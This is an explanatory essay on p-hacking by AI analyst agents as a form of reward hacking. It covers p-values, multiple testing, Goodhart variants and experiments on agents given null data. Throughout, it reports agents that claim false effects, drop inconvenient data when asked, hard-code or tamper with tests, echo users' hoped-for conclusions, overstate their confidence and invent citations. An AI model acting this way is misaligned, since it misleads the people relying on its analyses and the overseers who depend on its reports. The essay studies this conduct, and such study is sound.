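# Significance-seeking by AI analysts as a form of reward hacking

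## Statistical significance, p-hacking and reward hacking explained

An AI analyst is a language-model agent that writes and runs analysis code on a dataset and reports a conclusion. Researchers and companies now give these agents work that trained statisticians used to do, and the old worry that statisticians seek significance now applies to the agents too. Significance-seeking is the tendency, whatever its cause, to steer an analysis or its report towards a significant or positive result. It looks much like reward hacking, a familiar failure in which a trained AI system scores well on the measure its training rewards without achieving what the designers wanted the measure to capture.

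Suppose a labour economist gives an agent a survey of 2,000 workers and asks whether a training course raised their wages. Before handing over the file, she shuffles the wage column so that each wage is matched to a random worker. This makes the file null data, meaning that it contains no effect of the kind the agent is looking for, and any link between the course and wages is due to chance. The agent fits a regression and finds no significant effect. It then adds age and education, drops part-timers, takes the logarithm of wages, and looks only at women. Each attempt is a specification, meaning one complete set of analysis choices (sample, variables, controls, model and test). The agent tries twenty specifications, and one gives p = 0.03. It leaves out the other nineteen and reports that the course raised the wages of women under forty (p = 0.03), which is false even though the regression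 did produce that p-value.

### What a p-value measures

Suppose a coin lands heads in fifteen of twenty tosses. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, in about 4.1% of runs of twenty tosses, so the p-value is 0.041. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which contains the American Statistical Association's formal statement, defines a p-value more generally as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated statistical model were true. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. For the coin, this means that it is fair, and for the wage survey, that the course makes no difference.

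Many fields treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as statistically significant. In a test of whether a coin is fair, 15 heads in 20 tosses meets this threshold, while 14 heads gives p = 0.115, a null result, meaning that it does not reach the threshold. A difference of one toss is little reason to draw opposite conclusions about the coin, which is why Wasserstein and Lazar object to treating the threshold as a licence to claim a discovery.

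The calculation behind 0.041 assumes that the coin is fair, so the result can't be the probability that the coin is fair, though people often read it that way. Fifteen heads give the same p-value whether the coin came from a shop till or a conjuror's sleeve, even though the first coin is probably fair and the second probably crooked. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A coin that lands heads 50,500 times in 100,000 tosses gives a p-value of about 0.002, although a bias that small would hardly matter.

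Null results can mislead in the other direction, by missing a real effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 20 tosses give a significant result in only about 13% of runs, so an honest analyst would report no effect about seven times in eight. The detection rate, the share of datasets with a real effect on which an analyst reports one, is therefore about 13%. A large p-value may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

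### How searching produces false positives

The false-positive rate is the share of datasets with no real effect on which an analyst reports one. A 0.05 significance threshold guarantees a rate of at most 5% if the analyst chooses a single test before seeing the data.

Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%. Each test on null data has a 0.95 chance of a p-value above the threshold, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tests comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty and 79% for thirty. The agent's p = 0.03 needs the same correction. The smallest p-value from twenty independent tests on pure noise is 0.03 or lower about 46% of the time (1 − 0.97^20), so under that assumption the corrected p-value is about 0.46.

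An analyst who reports all twenty tests can correct for them. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0025, and the p-value of 0.03 is well above that. A reader of the agent's report cannot make this correction because the report omits the number of tests. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar describe selectively reported p-values as essentially uninterpretable and ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

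The 64% is an upper figure for the wage survey because the twenty regressions use largely the same workers and wages. Adding age to a regression usually changes the result only a little, so if one specification fails to reach significance, a similar one will probably fail too. Twenty identical tests would have the same false-positive rate as a single test, 5%. How far the rate rises above that depends on how much the specifications differ. Adding two control variables may change almost nothing, whereas separate analyses of twenty groups with no members in common are independent and have the full 64% rate.

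In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much choices that psychologists commonly make inflate the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 random samples with no true effect, starting from two conditions of 20 observations each, and counted how often at least one of a permitted set of analyses was significant.

| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives at p < .05 | False positives at p < .01 |
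|---|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes (correlated at 0.50) and test each one and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Test, and if the result is not significant, add 10 observations per condition and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Test with no control, with gender as a control, or with an interaction between gender and treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any pair, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
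| The first two together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The three tests in the first row are correlated, so they give 9.5% false positives instead of the 14.3% that three independent tests would give. But the researcher can also combine choices, trying every outcome with every control and every pair of conditions, and four choices that look harmless one at a time together produce a false positive in about 61% of samples. Even with a stricter threshold of .01, all four together give 21.5%, more than twenty times the nominal 1%.

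Peeking at the data raises the false-positive rate more than the second row suggests. In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 observations per condition, tested after adding each new observation per condition, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per condition. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey cited by Simmons and colleagues, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results.

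They also ran a real experiment to show how such a paper would read. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After controlling for father's age, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). These numbers were accurate, but the short version omitted that the full study had 34 students, a third song and about ten other questions, and that they checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also omitted that p was .33 without the control for father's age.

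The blog Replication Index, in *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), credits the paper with shaking mainstream psychology by suggesting that most published results in the field could be false positives. The simulation alone does not establish this, because its 61% false-positive rate applies to null data and a researcher who uses all four freedoms every time. Estimating the rate in the published literature would also require knowing how often researchers study effects that do not exist and how hard they search for significant results when they do.

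### Searching on purpose and searching without noticing

P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting a significant one as if it had been the only test. The economics paper *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) lists the usual methods: suppressing inconvenient experiments, stopping data collection at a convenient time, dropping observations or outcomes, transforming the data, and choosing controls or statistical specifications that give the desired result. Textbook critical values, the thresholds for statistical significance, are calculated on the assumption that researchers do none of this.

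The term "p-hacking" suggests cheating, and Gelman and Loken (2013) came to regret its spread. *The garden of forking paths* distinguishes two procedures that both inflate error. In the first, called fishing, the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. In the second, the researcher runs only one test but chooses it after looking at the data, and would have chosen another if the data had been different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. The predicted pattern might appear only among men, which fits a theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits a theory that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one sensible test, finds p below 0.05, and can truthfully deny fishing. The p-value is still wrong because it depends on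 what the researcher would have done with other data, and other data could have led to a different test that was also significant.

Simmons and colleagues mostly blamed researchers' self-serving readings of ambiguous choices, with no intent to deceive. In the roughly 30 articles they looked through, some researchers had discarded reaction times under 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others had set the cutoff at 150, 200 or 300. Each of these cutoffs is defensible, so a researcher can always justify the one that happened to give a significant result.

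An AI analyst may fit a hundred models and select among them, or it may notice a gap among younger women in a summary table and run a single regression on that group. The log of executed code reveals the selection in the first case, but in the second it shows only one test and appears clean. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the data and rerunning the same agent from the beginning to see what it would have done, which they can't do with a human analyst.

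Agents also make the search faster and less expensive. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had each agent fit ten candidate models in each of ten rounds and then select one of the hundred as its final report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A human team would have needed days, and would have run out of patience or money long before the hundredth model. Classical tests assume that the researcher names the hypothesis before looking at the data, and *Inference after coding agents* (2026) observes that coding agents depart from this assumption much further than people did. The paper proposes selective replay, a method for detecting selective reporting by agents and restoring valid p-values afterwards. It acknowledges that agents are sometimes cautious about p-hacking without being prompted, but argues that this caution cannot provide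 a statistical guarantee.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes people and agents searching together for significant results in A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. In a number of sessions the agent recommended steps that amount to p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some experimenters asked for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a valid reason to exclude a particular date, and occasionally got what they asked for. The company now audits finished sessions for such requests. Because the experimenters wanted positive results, and some made that clear in their requests, this is better evidence that agents will help with p-hacking than that they start it unprompted.

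"LLM hacking", as Baumann, Röttger and colleagues use the term in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), is related to p-hacking. Despite the similar name, it has no necessary connection with how the model was trained. They study researchers who use a language model to label texts, for instance by political stance, and then run statistics on the labels. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt can change the conclusion. By choosing among the models and prompts tested in the paper, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Here a human does the searching, and does it while the data are being made, before the analysis begins.

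### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, using a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set those values in stages, which they mix and repeat in different ways.

In the longest stage of training, the model learns to imitate text. The developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text, and at each point the model predicts the next fragment. A procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. The trained model continues text in the style of its sources, which include scientific papers. Prestigious journals seldom publish null findings, as Simmons and colleagues noted in 2011, so a model that imitates papers has probably seen far more successful hypotheses than failed ones.

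Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model acts, its behaviour is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome-rewarded training, the score depends only on the final result. For example, the model might make many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with automatic checks. When an attempt ends correctly, every step in it is rewarded, good or bad. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), on how models solve science problems, points out that under such a score, guessing an answer and checking it always beats giving up, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or found it by search. The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts and suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step.

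For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers use human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model learns whatever the reward model has picked up, including its mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard example, in which a model writes long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality. If raters also prefer agreement, the model may become sycophantic, favouring what a user seems to want over what the evidence supports.

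### Reward hacking and the comparison with p-hacking

Programming offers a simple example of reward hacking. A developer wants a function that decides whether a number is prime, and checks it with four tests: 2, 9, 17 and 20. The model writes code that answers correctly for those four numbers and returns "not prime" for everything else. It gets full marks, but the function is wrong about 7. Passing the tests was a proxy, something measurable that the developer rewarded in place of the real goal, working code. Present-day agents do hard-code answers to automated tests, and sometimes tamper with the tests themselves, as Rogero (2026) documents in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. When an agent does this during training, the high score reinforces the behavior.

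Researchers also build tasks to provoke reward hacking. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can get a perfect score only by breaking a rule. The equivalent sign of cheating in data analysis would be reporting an effect in nearly every file that had been shuffled to remove any real effect. An honest analysis will occasionally produce a false positive too, so the evidence of cheating would be a high rate of them.

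The idea of reward hacking is about a decade old. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In everyday use, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, the term covers two overlapping things. Sometimes the score itself is flawed, and the system earns it by following the rules without doing what the designer intended. Sometimes the score is reasonable, and the system exploits a flaw in the environment around it. An agent that searches regression specifications until one gives p < 0.05 would be an example of the first, and an agent that edited the data file would be an example of the second. Neither requires any intent to deceive. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming, where "specification" means the designer's statement of the task,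 not a regression specification.

Reward hacking can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero counts as reward hacking a case in which researchers trained models to recognise pneumonia from labelled chest scans, but the models learned to recognise which hospitals had more pneumonia. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. On this broad usage, a model can reward hack by exploiting any stand-in for the real goal.

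In *Scientific slop*, Greenbaum (2026), a scholar of law and genomics, draws the most direct comparison with p-hacking, through what he calls the reward function problem. Journals rewarded significant findings, publication counts came to stand for quality, and researchers adapted by p-hacking and reporting selectively. He argues that an AI system that learns from successful science would learn the features of work that gets accepted and cited, and would favor truth only to the extent that it goes along with those features. One difference, in his view, is that researchers who bend a threshold usually know it and feel some guilt or fear for their reputation, while an AI system has no such restraint unless someone builds one in.

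Greenbaum's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. His point about the missing brake seems too strong, given the caution that *Inference after coding agents* describes, though much of what he fears could still happen if the brake works only some of the time. Other authors come close to the comparison but don't make it in full. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) identifies sycophancy and "specification hacking" as risks when agents do research. It uses the second term to mean satisfying the letter of a task while violating its spirit. The A/B testing paper attributes its agents' p-hacking to sycophancy.

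Searching specifications for p < 0.05 resembles reward hacking because it satisfies a proxy without answering the economist's question, which is whether the course raised wages. The parallel is inexact in two ways. A programmer may retry a hundred times until the tests pass, and the earlier failures don't make the final code any worse. With a significance test, the retrying itself undermines the result, even if the specification the agent reports has no visible flaw. The agent in the wage example may also never have received a reward for significance. It could have picked up the habit by imitating published papers, or it could have been guessing what the economist hoped to hear. Whether the agent was rewarded, imitating or guessing, she would get the same paragraph reporting p = 0.03. To tell these cases apart, she would need to know how developers trained the agent and what it does when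 she changes the question.

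## Why rewarding significance favours false findings

An analyst rewarded for significant results can get more reward by running more tests, and will be wrong more often as a result. This follows from the arithmetic of testing and applies to people as well as AI. Whether significance-seeking by AI analysts counts as reward hacking depends largely on whether they were trained on such a reward.

### Hackable proxies

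Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing policies. A policy is a rule for how to act, such as "run one planned test per question", and every policy earns some average score on each reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the score on the proxy and lowers it on the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies A and B with

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B),

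where J is the total reward a policy can expect to earn.

Their example is a household robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that earns more never leaves the house dirtier, so this reward is unhackable. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, despite cleaning one room instead of two. A reward for significance resembles the attic reward because it counts claims but leaves out whether they are true.

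Suppose an AI analyst receives 1,000 questions like the economist's, and the effect is real in 100 of them. Each test uses a 5% significance threshold and has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time. An analyst that runs one planned test per question finds 80 of the 100 real effects and reports 45 false ones. It reports a significant result on 12.5% of questions and reaches the right conclusion on 93.5%. A second analyst runs 20 independent tests on each question and reports the most significant result. It finds practically all the real effects, but it also gets a significant result on 64% of the 900 questions with no effect. It reports a significant result on about 68% of questions and reaches the right conclusion on about 42%. Running 20 tests instead of one raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so it meets the definition of reward hacking.

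| Independent tests per question | Questions with a significant result | Correct conclusions | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never claims an effect) | 0% | 90.0% | no claims |
| 1 | 12.5% | 93.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 90.8% | 48% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 79.6% | 67% |
| 20 | 67.7% | 42.3% | 85% |

Accuracy improves with the first test and falls with every test after it, while the rate of significant results keeps climbing. Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with the same pattern. A developer who compared only the top two rows would see accuracy and the rate of significant results rise together, and might conclude that significance was safe to reward.

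Which policy is more accurate depends on how many of the questions have a real effect. If half of them do, one planned test gives 87.5% correct conclusions and the twenty-test search gives 68%. If more than about 75% do, the search becomes more accurate, because most of the effects it claims are then real regardless of how it finds them. The search also produces fewer false findings when its specifications overlap than when they are independent.

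Hackability also depends on the available policies. An analyst that can only stay silent or run one planned test can't exploit a reward for significance, since the planned test scores better on both measures. Fixing the analysis in advance works by removing the policies that would exploit the reward. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is available, including ones that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. They describe their definition as conservative. Since nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, the fact that significance is hackable is little evidence of how much harm rewarding it does.

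*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this is too restrictive and that a definition should set a minimum for the true reward. Under the resulting definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy must first be a reasonable target, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that does best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Take one planned test as the reference, and let a true claim count +1 and a false claim −1. Planned tests score 80 − 45 = 35 over the thousand questions. The policy with the most positive findings claims an effect every time and scores 100 − 900 = −800. Significance is therefore also hackable under this definition.

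### When a claim is worth making

Rewarding accuracy alone has the opposite fault, because it can favour an analyst that never claims an effect. Such an analyst is right on 900 of the 1,000 questions, or 90%, without looking at the data. One planned test per question is only 3.5 percentage points more accurate. If smaller studies cut power from 80% to 20%, planned testing gives 20 true claims and 45 false ones, and only 87.5% of its conclusions are correct. An analyst rewarded for accuracy would then do best by never claiming an effect, and would miss all 100 real ones.

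A more flexible reward gives true and false claims separate values. Let a true claim earn *g*, a false claim cost *l*, and silence earn nothing. If the effect is real with probability *q*, a claim earns *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l* on average. This is positive when *q*(*g* + *l*) > *l*, so the analyst should claim an effect only when

*q* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

In the example, a significant result from one planned test has an 80/125, or 64%, chance of being true. If the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a true one, the threshold for reporting is 50% and the analyst should report the result. If the penalty is twice the reward, the threshold is 67% and the analyst should not report it, even though p is below 0.05. A significant result from the twenty-test search has a 15% chance of being true, so the analyst should report it only if the penalty is less than about a sixth of the reward.

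A reward that gives credit for positive findings and ignores errors sets *l* to zero. The threshold is then also zero, so every claim raises the expected reward, however weak the evidence. Further searching raises it too, since it can only add claims. Rewarding accuracy amounts to setting *l* equal to *g*, which is sensible for some claims but far too lenient for others, such as the claim that a drug is safe.

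### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same calculation for factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that grading, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way. In their opening example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

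*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this a reward hacking dynamic, in which models learn to sound confident and fluent because those qualities are correlated with reward. Kalai and colleagues propose fixing the grading by telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. Putting *g* = 1 and *l* = *t*/(1 − *t*) into the reporting rule gives a threshold of *t*.

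Exam grading is only partly like rewarding significance, because it rewards a confident answer in either direction. If an examiner asked the 1,000 questions above and marked "effect" or "no effect" against an answer key, an agent that had to guess would do best to guess "no effect", which is right 90% of the time. This kind of grading explains why a model might hide its uncertainty. To explain a bias towards positive findings, the reward must also be higher for a positive answer than for a correct null one, and Kalai and colleagues give no evidence that it is.

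*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence about the thresholds that models apply in practice. Liu gave agents simulated monthly investment returns and asked whether they could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. The agents also stated the probability that their forecast would win. In all 3,990 runs of three commercial agents in the main experiments, the agent reported success exactly when that probability was at least 50%. This is the right threshold if a true claim gains as much as a false claim loses, so these agents did not report as if false claims carried no penalty.

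Their probabilities were too high, however. After a positive conclusion, the average stated probability was between 59% and 69%, depending on the agent, while the forecasts won between 35% and 48% of the time. Taken literally, these figures mean that the agents had a reasonable threshold but misjudged the evidence. But an agent that had already decided to report success might have picked a number above 50% to match, and the experiment can't exclude this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a lower threshold on a different kind of task. The model Gemma 27B answered questions when its confidence was above about 39%, which would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 63% of the reward for a correct one. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model adjusted to it only imperfectly.

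Rewarding honest probabilities instead of claims can also go wrong. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. A model could earn a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that training on such scores alone may improve calibration at the expense of accuracy, and sets out conditions under which a combined reward encourages both.

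### Which form of Goodhart's law applies

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and significance-seeking fits some of them much better than others.

Regressional Goodhart, the variant of Goodhart's law that fits best here, arises when a measure equals the goal plus noise, so that choosing the highest value of the measure also selects for noise. An agent that reports the smallest of twenty p-values does this because it selects a specification partly for its favourable random error. This can happen without any incentive, since a person who ran twenty tests out of curiosity and remembered only the best result would be misled in the same way.

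Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals, and it applies if somebody rewarded the agent for significance. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives the cobra effect, after the supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. The person setting the reward assumes that some other cause of the measure will stay fixed, and the person collecting it changes that cause. For p-values, that cause is the number of tests, which an agent rewarded for small p-values can raise from one to twenty. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a milder form, in which the rewarded agent only selects among what already exists. Searching specifications is an example of the milder form, since it leaves the data unchanged and makes the regressional problem worse.

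Causal Goodhart, in the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, would apply to an agent that edited the wage column, since the edit would change the p-value without changing the course. Extremal Goodhart applies when selection pushes the measure into a region where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. An agent might cause this by cutting the sample into groups so small that the formula for the p-value stopped working, but an ordinary search does not depend on the formula failing.

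In theory, the regressional kind is the least dangerous of the four. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise is normally distributed, selecting on the measure produces only a weak form of the law. The strong form, in which the best-scoring cases are actually worse than others, can appear when extreme errors are much more common. This is compatible with the drop from 93.5% to 42% accuracy, because choosing between results differs from choosing between policies. Among results from the same kind of search, a smaller p-value is still better evidence for an effect. Between policies, however, the one with more significant results has searched harder, so its results are weaker evidence.

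*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional problem is the easiest to solve, since Bayesian reasoning can discount a measure for its noise. The 64% and 15% above are discounted this way. They depend on how many tests were run, so most of the harm done by the economist's agent came from leaving nineteen tests out of its report.

The Goodhart label proves little about AI, though. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of the four-way scheme, doubts that the original law described the regressional kind, and points out that any definition that includes it is very broad. If picking the luckiest of twenty tests counts, then Goodhart's law applies to a curious person as well as a trained agent, and it doesn't explain how the agent came to behave as it does.

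### What counts as a reward

Writers use "reward hacking" for an AI analyst in three senses, and each calls for different evidence.

In the strict sense, a reward is a signal that shapes a model's weights, the adjustable values that developers set in training. On this reading, an agent seeks significance because training rewarded something that significant or positive findings happened to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues use this sense when they describe optimisation as producing a sequence of policies that tends towards higher proxy reward. Only evidence about training can show that an agent's significance-seeking arose this way.

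In a looser sense of reward hacking, the agent pursues a score that appears in its current task, with its weights fixed. For example, the economist might write "I need p below 0.05". *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures behaviour of this kind by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that let an agent score highly without building a better model. Judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. On a task whose data held no signal, the figure was only 16.3%, but this partly reflects how the judges counted. Agents on that task often read the hidden answers and used them to compare candidate models, and the judges' instructions did not treat this as hacking unless the leak carried over into the submitted solution. Comparing models this way is close to choosing specifications by their p-values.

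When nothing rewards significance-seeking, it resembles reward hacking only in the loosest sense. A model trained only to imitate text might report positive findings because papers do. Copying the habits of the literature meets its training objective as intended, so the fault lies in the choice of text to imitate.

More than one of these may be true of the same agent. Training might instil a general habit of pursuing any visible score, which would appear only when a task contained one. Deleting the target from the request would stop the behaviour in that session without removing the habit.

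### Four explanations for one false report

The economist's false paragraph about women under forty has four possible causes, each of which needs a different experiment to test. The agent may have learned to optimise a proxy in training, imitated published papers, done what the user seemed to want, or made a statistical error.

| Explanation | What the researcher changes | What follows if the explanation is right |
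|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy optimisation | Train copies of one model on rewards that differ only in how much positive findings earn | The copy that earned more for positive findings claims more effects on null data, even under a neutral request |
| Imitation of published papers | Test the model before any reward training, or add many null results to the text it learns from | The tilt appears before reward training and shrinks as null results become common |
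| Compliance with the request | Keep the data and reverse what the user hopes to find | Conclusions reverse with the user's hopes |
| Statistical error | Supply a correct procedure, and try questions where a significant result is unwelcome | False claims fall with the procedure, and are otherwise just as common when unwelcome |

The closest attempt at such a separation concerns a different fault, inventing citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at several stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Base models, which have only learned to imitate text, invented citations 4.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for models that had further training. Naboulsi then kept each model's weights fixed and added a request for citations to the prompt. Fabrication rose sharply in the further-trained models but did not rise in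 the original three base models. This looks like the effect of rewarding answers that seem well supported.

But further training did not raise fabrication most where inventing a source was most tempting. Naboulsi had preregistered that prediction, and it would have been the clearest sign of reward hacking. A simpler explanation for the main result is that further training teaches models to follow instructions, so they respond more strongly to a request for citations. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", and proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training. The same objection would apply to a finding that AI analysts claim more effects after training than before, because developers change many things between those two stages and the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

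Imitation is plausible because language models copy faults from their training text. Kalai and colleagues note that base models replicate factual errors in that text, and that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. If models learn significance-seeking by imitation, it should be strongest in the base model. However, base models are poor at carrying out whole analyses, so a researcher would have to test them on smaller steps, such as completing a paper's results section from a table of estimates.

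The evidence for compliance is stronger, but harder to interpret than it looks. Liu added one sentence to the task, saying either that earlier research had found a genuine signal or that success was very unlikely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported success on 61% of datasets after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one, and the difference was even larger for the other two commercial agents. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and got opposing conclusions from the same data, even after they had shuffled the data to remove any effect. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* cites work by Asher and colleagues in which an agent that refuses to p-hack can be persuaded to do it by a request for valid reasons to drop inconvenient data.

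An agent may also have a good reason to respond to Liu's sentences, because earlier research is evidence, and a careful analyst should need less from new data if past studies found the effect. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tries to separate belief from motive. It measures what agents believe in advance, for example that manipulation is more likely in a Venezuelan election than in an American one, and then examines how long they search, which specification they fit last and which one they report. Two agents with different prior beliefs can run the same analysis and honestly disagree about what it means, whereas a motivated agent should keep searching until the result suits it. Assigning agents a belief may also be becoming a less effective way to steer them, since *Inference after coding agents* found that the latest models resist it.

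*Inference after coding agents* describes agents that correct their p-values for the number of tests but still report too many false findings, because they choose which tests to count after seeing the data. An honest analyst could easily make this mistake. It produces errors in only one direction, because a forgotten correction always makes a result look stronger. A surplus of positive findings therefore doesn't prove that the agent was seeking them.

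Liu's last experiment shows that ignorance can't be the whole explanation. He told the three commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no signal at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. He did not tell them how, but their false claims nearly disappeared. The agents could evidently apply a stricter standard and had not done so unprompted. They also became worse at finding real signals. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three, detected the strongest signal in 6% of datasets with the instruction and 59% without it. A conventional test that made false claims about 1% of the time would have detected it in about 25%. An agent that had learned to seek positive findings and one that was trying to please could both have obeyed the new instruction, so the experiment does not distinguish between those two explanations.

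## What AI analysts conclude when the data contain no effect

Researchers can measure how readily an analyst reports effects that don't exist by giving it data containing no effect and counting its positive findings. Liu did this with four AI agents and simulated investment returns. He also gave them data with a weak signal, so his experiment measures both detection and false-positive rates.

### Four agents and 110 datasets of noise

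Each agent received 700 months of returns on an invented asset and eight other series that might help to predict them. Liu asked it to build a forecasting model that it believed would beat the historical average, which predicts the mean of all returns so far. The agent worked in Python and could make up to 40 calls to run code and try specifications. It then concluded that its model would beat the average, that its model would not, or that it had found nothing predictable and was stopping. Only the first counts as a positive conclusion. Liu then scored the model on the next 360 months, which the agent never saw.

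He generated the returns with the equation

r_{t+1} = μ + βx_t + ε_{t+1},

where r is the monthly return, x is the previous month's value of one of the eight series, and ε is random noise. When β is zero, nothing predicts returns and the dataset is null data. Otherwise Liu chose β so that x explained 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variation in returns. The other seven series never had any connection with returns, but some drifted slowly, and a slowly drifting series can move in step with returns for years by luck. To stop the agents from recognising familiar data, he rescaled the series at random and turned some of them upside down. Of the 350 datasets in the main experiment, 110 were null.

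For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same datasets: nine regressions, one for each series and one for the average return over the previous twelve months, followed by Holm's correction for multiple tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Over 700 months, a predictor of the strongest kind gives a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2.7 on average. A single planned test is significant above 1.96, but the largest of nine t-statistics must exceed about 2.8 after the correction, so the conventional test should miss such a signal roughly half the time.

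| | Positive conclusions on the 110 null datasets | Positive conclusions on the 80 datasets with the strongest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% |

All four agents made more false claims than the test, a comparison Liu had specified before running the agents. The test produced nine false positives. A 5% rate would give five or six, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that Liu ran locally, barely distinguished signal from noise. It claimed success 40% of the time on the 80 null datasets built in the same way as the signal datasets, and 44% of the time when the signal was strongest.

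### Why higher detection is not better detection

Terra found 84% of the strongest signals and the conventional test found 56%, but these rates alone don't show that Terra is better, because an analyst who claims success every time would find 100%. To compare the two fairly, Liu loosened the test's threshold until it made false claims as often as each agent did, then compared how many real signals each found.

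He did this in two ways. When he set the threshold using 8,000 fresh null datasets, the three commercial agents found fewer signals than the equally permissive test, by 10 percentage points for Opus and Sol and 3 for Terra. When he set it using the null datasets that the agents had analysed, Opus was 6 points ahead of the test, Sol 1 point behind and Terra 11 points ahead. The two methods disagree because the agents' null datasets were unusually misleading. At least one series looked significant on its own in 51% of them, compared with 39% in the larger simulation. The uncertainty intervals for all six differences include zero. Most of Terra's apparent advantage therefore comes from how readily it makes claims. Qwen was behind the test by 42 points on one method and 26 on the other, and neither interval includes zero.

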